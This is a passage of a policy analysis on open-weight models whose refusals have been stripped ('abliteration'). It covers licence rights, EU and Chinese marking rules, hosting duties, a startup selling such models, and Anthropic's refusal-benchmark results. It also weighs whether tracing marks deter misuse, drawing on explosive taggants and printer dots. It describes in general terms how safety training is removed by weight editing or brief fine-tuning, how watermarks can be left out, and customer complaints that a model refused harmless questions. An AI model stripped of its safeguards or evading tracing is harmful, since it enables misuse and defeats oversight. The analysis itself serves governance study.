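On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no", names the Chinese model it started from and describes how it edited the weights. Because the company has published this information, nobody needs a lineage test or a refusal scan to establish what happened to the model. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company was still trading more than seven weeks after the launch and had added a cheaper model made from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Neither article mentions any legal action against the company.

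### What a developer can claim under its licence

A licence permits people to copy and use a model's weights, usually on conditions. A lineage match helps the developer only if whoever modified the model broke one of those conditions.

Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models prohibit attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", and anyone who passes on a modified version has to pass on the restrictions too. To enforce the prohibition against the publisher of an abliterated Gemma, Google would have to show that the model came from Gemma, that someone had deliberately removed its refusals, and that the publisher was responsible and bound by the terms. A lineage test and a comparison with the parent model could provide much of the evidence for the first two points. The publisher might still argue that "safety filters" means separate programs that screen prompts and answers, not refusals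 trained into the weights.

Since Llama 3.1, Meta's licences have required anyone who distributes a model made from Llama, or trained on its output, to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Once a lineage test has linked a suspect model to Llama, compliance is easy to check from the name. The rule is harder to enforce against a student model trained on Llama's answers, because the evidence of distillation is weaker. A correctly named model can still have had its safety measures removed, but the Llama 3.2 use policy prohibits removing them intentionally.

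The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone modify, republish and sell a model, provided that the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. Apache 2.0 also requires a note on any changed files. Neither licence forbids removing a model's refusals, so a perfect lineage match shows only that someone did what the developer had allowed. The match could still matter if the publisher had hidden the model's origin and dropped the notices, but the publisher could put that right by restoring the notices.

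| Licence | Rule on removing refusals | What a lineage match could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gemma terms | Prohibits circumventing "safety filters" | A breach, together with evidence of removal |
| Llama 3.2 | Prohibits removing safety measures | The same, or a breach of the naming rule |
| GLM-5.3 | None | That a very large hosting company needed Z.ai's approval |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | That the publisher left out required notices |

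*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have now both switched to Apache 2.0. Models released earlier generally keep their original terms unless the developer changes them. The exact version of the parent model therefore matters, because removing refusals could breach the licence of an older Gemma model but be permitted for a newer one.

Some leading Chinese developers have instead made their licences more restrictive, though mainly to control who makes money from their models. Kimi K3's licence requires a commercial agreement from companies that run the model for others or offer to fine-tune it. MiniMax M3's licence requires one from companies above a certain revenue and also prohibits some uses.

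GLM-5.3, the model Abliteration started from, has a new licence. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes it as almost word for word the MIT licence, with explicit rights to fine-tune the model, make derivatives and sell them. The one added condition is passing a security review by Z.ai, the developer, before any commercial use. It applies only to businesses that give others access to the model and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over 12 months. Abliteration was founded in 2025 and is presumably far smaller, so Z.ai seems to have no claim against it for removing the refusals. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which doesn't have this condition.

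### Who can sue, and for what

If a licence prohibits removal, normally only the developer can enforce it. The developer can end the licence, ask a court to order the publisher to stop, and claim damages, though it would struggle to show a financial loss on a model it gives away. It must first learn of the breach. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that companies that release open-weight models have no idea how people are using them.

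Someone harmed with the help of a stripped model is not a party to the licence and would need a different claim, such as negligence. They would have to show that the modifier or seller acted carelessly and that this caused the harm. Proof of the model's ancestry would help with only a small part of that case.

Copyright would give the developer a stronger position than contract. It can bind people who never agreed to the licence, such as someone who got the weights from a friend, and in the United States it would let the developer send a takedown notice to the hosting site. But copyright protects human authorship, and it is unsettled whether weights produced by automatic training qualify. The developer might have to show that they do before the lineage evidence mattered. If it had released the weights under a permissive licence, it would usually lose anyway, because it had already given permission.

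### The EU's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it from the rule.

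A Code of Practice published on 10 June 2026 sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary and, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, adds no obligations to those in the Act. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that providers that don't sign have to show that their own measures work.

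According to Cooley's *EU AI Act*, the first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open models encode marks in the weights during training to make compliance easier for companies building on those models. That would have encouraged the use of the planted marks described earlier, some of which survive quantization and light fine-tuning.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) kept only a weaker version of the idea. It says that signatories who provide generative models "are encouraged" to implement watermarking at the model level, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It also describes model watermarking as a mark introduced while the system generates its output. A watermark in the sampling program would apparently fit that description, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can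 leave such a watermark out.

The firm commitments cover output. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark on all but very short text (the threshold for ordinary prose is 200 tokens) and provide a way to detect it. They may not offer tools meant to get around these marks. They must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, the information attached to a file about how it was made, though ordinary text can't carry any. For open-source models, they need only say in the documentation that leaving metadata in place is good practice.

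None of these commitments concerns refusals. A model stripped of its safety training can satisfy Article 50(2) if its text carries a working watermark, and an untouched model can breach it if its text is unmarked. To make a case, a regulator would need to show that a system's output was unmarked, that the accused company was its provider and that the company had put the system on the EU market. The regulator could test the first point by prompting the system for text and running the company's own detector on it. It wouldn't need to know which model the system came from or whether anyone had removed its safety training.

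Article 50 could still apply to a company that sells stripped models, because a company that offers one to EU customers as a service under its own name would probably count as the system's provider. Providers can rely on a mark that the original developer supplied, but Wilson Sonsini notes that they remain responsible for complying. If the original model came without a mark, the company would have to add one. Authorities can demand information, impose fines and order the company to mark the output, but it could keep selling the model once it complied.

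### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The duties include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If removing safeguards made someone the provider of a new model, an enforcement case could start with a lineage test and a comparison with the parent model.

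Removing a model's refusals would almost never make someone a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is indicative, not absolute, but removing refusals takes so little computing power that the exact figure hardly matters.

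Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The computing power needed to train the same model further is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold would be about 5 trillion tokens. Removing the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take one 500,000th of that. Abliteration, which edits the weights directly, needs even less computing power.

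The test measures how much training someone did, not how the training changed the model's behaviour. A company that trained a model extensively on medicine might become a provider even if the model refused as reliably as before, while someone who removed every refusal in an afternoon would not. Anyone who crosses the threshold has duties only for their modification, mainly to document it. The Act's strictest duties, to assess and reduce systemic risks, apply to the most powerful models and stay with the original developer when someone else makes a small change.

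### What hosting sites have to do

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site is generally not liable for illegal material a user uploads until it knows about it, and then it has to act quickly. A report containing a lineage match and a failed refusal test could give a site that knowledge. But the site has to act only if the model is illegal, and none of the EU rules above makes it illegal merely to remove a model's refusals. Unless the developer has a valid copyright claim, the site can usually decide under its own policy, as Hugging Face did when it removed one stripped version of GLM-5.3 and left another online.

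The United States has no federal rule requiring particular safeguards. Gizmodo reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme for checking the largest developers' models before release, with open-source models exempt. In late September, technology executives at a White House summit signed a document saying that AI companies should "self-police". *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the president called the document "morally binding".

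California comes closer to giving hosts a duty. Its AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add them, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, sites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. Under these rules, proof that someone had removed a system's ability to add disclosures would have legal consequences for both the developer and the host. The rules don't cover text or other kinds of tampering, so they wouldn't apply to a language model whose refusals had been removed.

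China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also concern content. Services must add visible labels and hidden metadata that identifies the provider, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge these labels or supply tools for doing so. A service may omit the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but it must then keep records for at least six months. Those records could help identify a person, whereas the EU's Code leaves logging optional. China also holds companies responsible for what their public generative AI services produce, so selling a stripped model there could be unlawful because of its answers, regardless of the model's origin.

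### The argument over commercial sale

Abliteration says its models have legitimate customers. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers the models for defence and government work, for trust and safety teams, and for red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026), another of its pages, argues that such customers want fewer refusals in valid work and can set their own rules for lawful use, with quotas and audits. The company also told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

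Some of the demand is understandable, since many customers complained that Claude Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology when Anthropic released it in June 2026. The customer-controlled rules may help an employer supervise its staff, but they are a weaker defence because a customer who wants to do harm can choose not to set any.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell dangerous abilities "without any regulation". Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market of companies selling jailbroken versions of other developers' models.

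Tests by Anthropic support the concern about what these models will do. The original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on three refusal benchmarks. After Anthropic abliterated it, it scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. Wright points out that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the debate, since it sells closed models that compete with open ones. Anthropic tested its own copy, so the scores don't show exactly how Abliteration's version behaves, but Abliteration advertises the same lack of refusals. Abliteration launched its cheaper model the week developers were rushing to fix two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites.

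A company that sells access to a model is in one way easier to hold accountable than someone who downloads one, because it has a name, an address and probably payment details for its customers. However, Abliteration advertises that it keeps no prompts or answers by default. This protects clients who do confidential security work, but investigators who trace a harmful text to the service may find no record of which customer requested it.

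Action against one seller might not interrupt the supply for long. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers stripped versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek from several providers through one address, and automatically switches providers if one is unavailable. The revenue condition in GLM-5.3's licence would probably not apply to such a service, because the licence excludes companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others.

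## Whether detectability deters misuse, above all in private

The chance of being traced should stop someone from misusing a model only if the penalty they expect is larger than what they hope to gain. In symbols, the person holds back if

D × I × S × F > G

D is the chance that someone detects the misuse, I is the chance that an investigator identifies the person responsible once the misuse is detected, and S is the chance that a penalty follows once the person is identified. F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain. Durlauf and Nagin use a simpler version to study prison sentences, multiplying the chance of punishment by the length of the sentence.

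Suppose a company publicly offers a stripped model where doing so is against the law. If the three chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 of the full penalty. Someone who misuses the same model at home might face chances of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, which give only 0.001. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. At these chances, deterring a gain of $10,000 would require a full penalty of about $28,000 for the company and $10 million for the private user.

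Better detection alone would not close this gap. Even if detection were certain, the private user would expect only 0.05 of the penalty, because investigators would seldom identify the person responsible. If no law or licence forbids what the person did, S is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero however good the detector is.

### Why a larger penalty can't make up for a small chance

In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught, but research on crime suggests that people don't respond this way. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. It adds that even a draconian punishment deters people little if they think they are unlikely to be caught.

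Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, makes the more exact claim that people are deterred by the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of the consequences. Among deterrents, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Tyler also notes that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

These findings give one reason for optimism about tracing, because a mark or a lineage test affects the chance of being caught, not the size of the penalty. But a private user is so unlikely to be caught that a $10 million fine would probably not deter them, even if a court could collect it.

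People also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A mark that nobody has heard of can't deter anyone. Announcing it might deter some people, but others would then know what to remove.

The studies of model marks described earlier measured how often a detector works, not whether detection changed anyone's behaviour. The closest evidence for that comes from other products that manufacturers have marked.

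### Taggants in explosives

In the late 1970s the US Congress considered requiring manufacturers to add taggants to explosives. The leading design was a microscopic plastic chip with a colour code, made by 3M and meant to survive the blast. An investigator who found chips in the debris could read the code, identify the batch and obtain a list of its last legal buyers. Like most marks in models, a taggant identified only the product, so investigators needed sales records and further work to find the person who used it.

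The Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) examined the proposal for Congress. The office looked for data to calculate how many bombings taggants would solve or deter, but called this "an impossible task", so it had to rely partly on opinion. It sent a questionnaire to about 950 members of a police chiefs' association, and about 15% replied.

Around 30% of those who replied thought that taggants would deter more than a quarter of bombers. The share was almost 50% for bombings motivated by revenge and 40% for crimes of passion, but only about 25% for terrorists, criminals and psychopaths. These answers may be too optimistic because the explanation sent with the questionnaire wrongly implied that taggants could identify the last legal buyer, when they could only produce a list of buyers.

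The study also allows a rough estimate of a bomber's risk of conviction. An explosion is hard to miss, so D was close to 1. But fewer than 10% of bombings led to a trial, and well under half of those tried were convicted. A bomber's overall chance of conviction was therefore below 5%, which is still at least ten times the illustrative figure for a private user of a model.

Taggants did help in one criminal case while manufacturers were testing them. The National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use* reports that four companies put them in 6.4 million pounds of explosives. In May 1979 a bomb in a truck killed a man in Maryland. According to the Spokesman-Review, detectives found taggants in the wreckage and traced the explosive to a dealer in West Virginia. The list of buyers included James McFillin, and a court convicted him that December. But according to the Office of Technology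 Assessment, McFillin was already a prime suspect, so the taggants added to other evidence against him. Congress cut the programme's funding in 1980.

Switzerland made taggants compulsory the same year. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) reports that Swiss investigators found taggants after 63 of the 254 bombings between 1984 and 1994. They solved 44% of those cases, compared with 16% of the others.

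The taggants may not explain this difference. Investigators find them only when the bomber used a tagged commercial explosive, and Swiss law required buyers of commercial explosives to hold a licence and sellers to keep records. Homemade bombs may simply be harder to trace. Even if taggants accounted for the whole difference, they would have multiplied the chance of solving a case by only 2.75. The same improvement would raise the private user's 0.001 to less than 0.003.

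Solving a higher share of cases also doesn't prove deterrence. Swiss bombings became less frequent, but the National Research Council reports that observers credited political changes in the region, and credited the rules on licensing, storage and tagging only "to some extent". Its committee thought it reasonable to suppose that well-publicised taggants would make some bombers more reluctant, but was "unaware of any evidence to support this belief". It recommended against making taggants compulsory in the United States, mainly because of the cost.

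Marking a model is cheaper in one respect, since a developer plants the mark once and every copy then carries it. Taggants would have raised the price of a common mining explosive by at least 60%. In most other respects the comparison is unfavourable to model marks:

- A bomb leaves a crime scene for investigators to search. Private use of a model may leave nothing that anyone else ever sees.
- Removing the chips from an explosive would have taken a lot of time and effort. Further training can weaken a mark in a model, and anyone who runs the model can leave out a watermark added during sampling.
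- A taggant could point to the buyers of one batch. A public model is in effect a single batch with millions of buyers, unless the developer marks each recipient's copy.

### Stopping an act and tracing it afterwards

The best evidence of deterrence in the 1980 study concerns airports. Before 1973, hijackers seized between 20 and 30 flights from US airports a year. In 1973 the United States began to screen every passenger, and the number fell to one that year and averaged 4.5 a year afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that visible screening explained much of the fall, and that armed marshals and less welcoming treatment of hijackers abroad explained part of it.

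Screening makes a hijacking less likely to succeed, while a taggant in the debris only makes a later arrest more likely, and the study treats these as quite different kinds of deterrence. Most methods for tracing models are like the taggant, because they can identify a model only after someone has published it or its output. A hosting site that tested every upload for missing refusals would be more like airport screening, since a publisher could expect the upload to fail. The hijacking figures therefore support checks at publication more than marks that someone might find later.

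### Tracking dots from printers

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) explains that the pattern encodes the manufacturer, the printer's serial number, and the date and time of printing. The pattern is more specific than most model marks. It resembles a mark placed in one recipient's copy of a model, because the serial number may lead to the printer's buyer.

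Researchers at the university examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. They built a tool that reads the dots and can also scramble them, so the mark did not stay secret or secure. They couldn't get an official explanation of the dots' purpose from the manufacturers, most of which declined to comment, or from the central-bank group on counterfeiting that one manufacturer had suggested. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* states, in an abstract quoted by Schneier, that no law requires the manufacturers to track users in this way. With so little public information, many counterfeiters may never have heard of the dots, which would limit deterrence.

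The best-known case involving the dots is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who leaked a secret report to a news outlet. TU Dresden's account repeats reports that the dots identified Winner, but the FBI described a different route. In the *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), an agent wrote that creases in the leaked document suggested someone had printed it and carried it out. An internal audit showed that six people had printed it. Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017) quotes the next step, a check of the six people's work computers, which showed that Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. Fortune (2017) likewise judged that the traces on work computers did far more to expose Winner than the dots did.

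The access log was useful here because it contained only six names and the agency could check those people's work computers. A developer has no right to search the computers of people who download its model.

### Where private use leaves traces

Someone who uses a stripped model at home might still leave evidence in four places.

- *The download.* A hosting site may record an account or an internet address. But a person can also download the official model and strip it with a single command, in which case the record looks like everyone else's. If one in 100,000 downloads of gpt-oss-120b led to serious misuse, a month's log would contain about 30 of them among three million. Such a log might confirm where a suspect got a model, but it is a poor way of finding the suspect.
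- *Rented computing.* The largest models need more memory than a home computer has. Renting processors normally leaves an account, a payment and connection records. The rental company would know that a customer had run something, though not necessarily which model it was or what it wrote. Smaller models run on a laptop and leave no such record.
- *Published output.* Text or images become visible to others once the user posts or sends them. A planted mark might then identify the model if the text is long enough and the mark has survived, but the account that sent the material will usually say more about the person.
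- *A seized device.* Investigators who have the computer have the weights, so they can use the most reliable lineage tests and compare the model's refusals with its parent's. By then, though, they already have a suspect. The saved prompts, messages and files are likely to be better evidence of what the person did.

Only published output is likely to start an investigation. The other three mainly help investigators who already have a name.

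### United States v. Anderegg

In the US criminal case *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) sets out the government's allegations against a private user who came to the attention of the police. A jury has not yet tested them. Anderegg, a software engineer, allegedly installed the open image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it produce sexual images, and used it to generate such images of children.

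In October 2023 Meta told the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such tips in the United States, that an Instagram user had sent images of this kind to a minor. Police linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched his home and devices. The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* says the devices contained the prompts he had used.

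The police never needed a watermark or a lineage test. Investigators knew which model had produced the images because the user had told the minor about it in the same conversation. A watermark could have confirmed that the images came from Stable Diffusion, but it would not have identified the user, because so many people have that program.

The model's origin played a small part in the government's case. According to the full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors planned to prove at trial that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They wanted this evidence to show the connection with interstate commerce that the federal possession charge requires, not to identify him.

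Online services can already recognise some illegal images effectively. *USA v. Peter Braun*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, describes how Microsoft and Google compare the hashes of users' files with those of known abuse images. A newly generated image won't be among the known images. A mark that identified AI output could help a service notice such images, but only after the user had uploaded or sent them.

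One case can't show how often private misuse is discovered, and known cases make discovery look more likely than it is. Anderegg allegedly sent images to someone else through a large company's service. A person who kept everything on one laptop would be much less likely to appear in any court record.

### What the court decided about private possession

Anderegg was charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a minor. On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The other three charges remain.

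The court relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects a person's right to possess obscene material at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child. The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children and make it harder to prosecute people who possess images of real abuse. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected these arguments and that only the Supreme Court could reconsider them.

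The decision is narrow, because the government had conceded that the images in the charges didn't depict a real child and relied only on possession at home. Under *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), states may punish people who possess such images of real children, even at home. The ruling doesn't concern someone who keeps a stripped language model or uses one to plan an attack.

The ruling may not settle the law either. The court had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, and two of its three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court should clarify the law.

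For now, the ruling means that federal prosecutors in that court's territory can't punish someone merely for keeping such images at home, even if the police have complete proof. For possession alone, S is zero, so better tracing adds no deterrence. Anderegg still faces a separate charge for using a model to produce the images. The law can also penalise later acts such as sending an image, which is when others are most likely to notice.

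### Who might be deterred

Companies with a reputation to protect are the easiest to deter, because they have customers, a known address and assets that a court can reach. Huawei denied the accusation about Pangu within a day, which suggests that even an unproven match can worry a large company. A company such as Abliteration advertises that its models don't refuse, so public proof that its model was stripped would only confirm its advertising. Deterring it would take a legal penalty.

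People who publish stripped models under a pseudonym have less to lose. Most of them also openly label the models as stripped, so D is already close to 1 and a better detector would hardly change the penalty they expect.

For casual users, convenience probably matters more than the risk of a penalty. They may be curious, or annoyed by a refusal, and they gain little from misuse, so even a slight risk might deter some of them if they believed in it. But they rarely publish enough for anyone to trace, and if they learned that, a warning about hidden marks would no longer deter them.

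Committed criminals have more to gain and are more willing to take precautions. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that professional criminals accept the risk of arrest as part of the job, and that dedicated terrorists are more interested in attention than in protecting themselves. Some groups claimed credit for their bombings, and for them attribution is part of the gain.

These people may be few but still cause much of the harm. In the FBI figures used in the 1980 study, terrorists and criminals carried out about 23% of the bombings for which investigators had established a motive. Some of these, the separatist terrorists and the more professional criminals, accounted for almost 40% of the bombings that caused casualties or serious damage. A mark that deterred half of all misuse might therefore prevent much less than half of the harm.

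Deterrence is weakest against someone who plans a single catastrophic act, such as releasing a pathogen. They may not expect to survive or may not care about punishment. Evidence gathered afterwards can't undo the harm, and an arrest wouldn't prevent another attack because they planned only one.

Deterrence would still be valuable if it worked on such people. Suppose ten people each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%, and deterring five of them would lower it to 4.9%. But the threat of later punishment probably affects these people least, so it matters more whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all.

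### What tracing can do without deterring the user

One reply to these doubts is that private users often depend on suppliers who aren't private. Someone else may have stripped the model, converted it to a convenient format and hosted it. Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so deterring a few suppliers might remove many of the ready-made versions. Users could still strip a model themselves.

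Attribution can also guide an investigation that has begun for other reasons. Swiss investigators found taggants useful for tracking stolen explosives and for linking bombings by the same person. Marks in text might likewise help trace several fraud campaigns to the same model. This would be weak evidence that the same people ran them if the model were popular, since unrelated criminals could easily choose it, but much stronger evidence if the copy were rare or individually marked.

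The mark would be one clue among several. Forensic experts from four countries told the National Research Council that many kinds of evidence together identify a bomber. The investigations of McFillin, Winner and Anderegg also combined many kinds of evidence.

A third use is to guide the developer's next release. If harmful material repeatedly came from one model, its developer could learn which abilities people were misusing and filter the next release's training data more strictly. The developer would need to find enough of the material to see a pattern, and marks fade most in the kinds of text that later training affects. It also couldn't withdraw the version already in circulation. Still, this benefit seems more dependable than deterring the private user, because the developer only has to know which model was involved, and nobody has to identify or punish the user.

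### Moving to unmarked models

Someone who fears a mark can choose a model without one. Police told the Office of Technology Assessment that bombers generally use whatever explosive is easiest to get. Bombers seldom used homemade explosives in the United States, but in countries with strict controls on commercial explosives, such as West Germany and England, homemade ones made up as much as 85–90% of those used in bombings. Other differences between the countries may explain part of this contrast, but it suggests that bombers can adapt when the easiest source becomes risky.

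Experts disagreed about how many bombers would adapt to taggants. Almost all explosives specialists in industry and government believed that bombers could evade them. Almost all specialists in policing and terrorism thought that most bombers wouldn't take the trouble, even though the knowledge and equipment weren't very hard to get. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed with the second group, pointing out that airport screening had worked well despite known ways to get past it.

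Avoiding a marked model is much easier than making an explosive and carries no risk of injury. The makers of the leading open models don't report using marks, so a user who wants an unmarked model can take almost any of them. If one developer began to mark its models, people worried about the marks could switch to a competitor's. The developer would then bear the drawbacks of marking while the misuse continued elsewhere.

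If all the leading developers marked their new models, anyone switching to an unmarked model would have to use an older and usually less capable one, and the gap would widen with each release. The gap might matter a great deal to someone who needed a recent model to find software vulnerabilities, but hardly at all to someone writing fraudulent emails.

Delay in requiring marks also does more harm with models than with explosives. The National Research Council advised the US government to develop a good taggant and require it only if the threat increased. That was reasonable for a product that people use up, because tagged explosives would gradually have replaced the old stock. Copies of a model don't run out, so every capable model that a developer releases without a mark will stay available without one.

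### The effect on lawful private use

The risk of being traced may most deter people who are doing nothing wrong. A doctor, security researcher or journalist has a career to lose, so even a small chance of a false accusation could outweigh the benefit of using a stripped model. The risk of being traced won't deter a criminal who has already accepted the risk of prison. The two estimates put the malicious share of applications built on stripped models at 6% and 25%, so a large majority may be legitimate.

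Printer dots have raised the same concern. TU Dresden reports that the European Parliament concluded that they "might violate the right to protection of personal data". Researchers there released their tool for scrambling the dots partly to protect the anonymity of whistleblowers.

How much lawful use a scheme discourages depends on what it records. A mark that is the same in every copy should worry few people, because it doesn't identify the user. A different mark in each copy, combined with compulsory registration, would most increase the chance of identifying a private user, so stronger deterrence tends to bring a greater loss of privacy.

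Switzerland's explosives law gives some idea of the burden on sellers and buyers. Besides taggants, it required secure storage, a course and an examination for every buyer, and five years of sales records. The National Research Council reports that the storage rules cut the number of retailers from almost 300 to fewer than 50, and that the expense of getting a licence led most farmers to stop using explosives.
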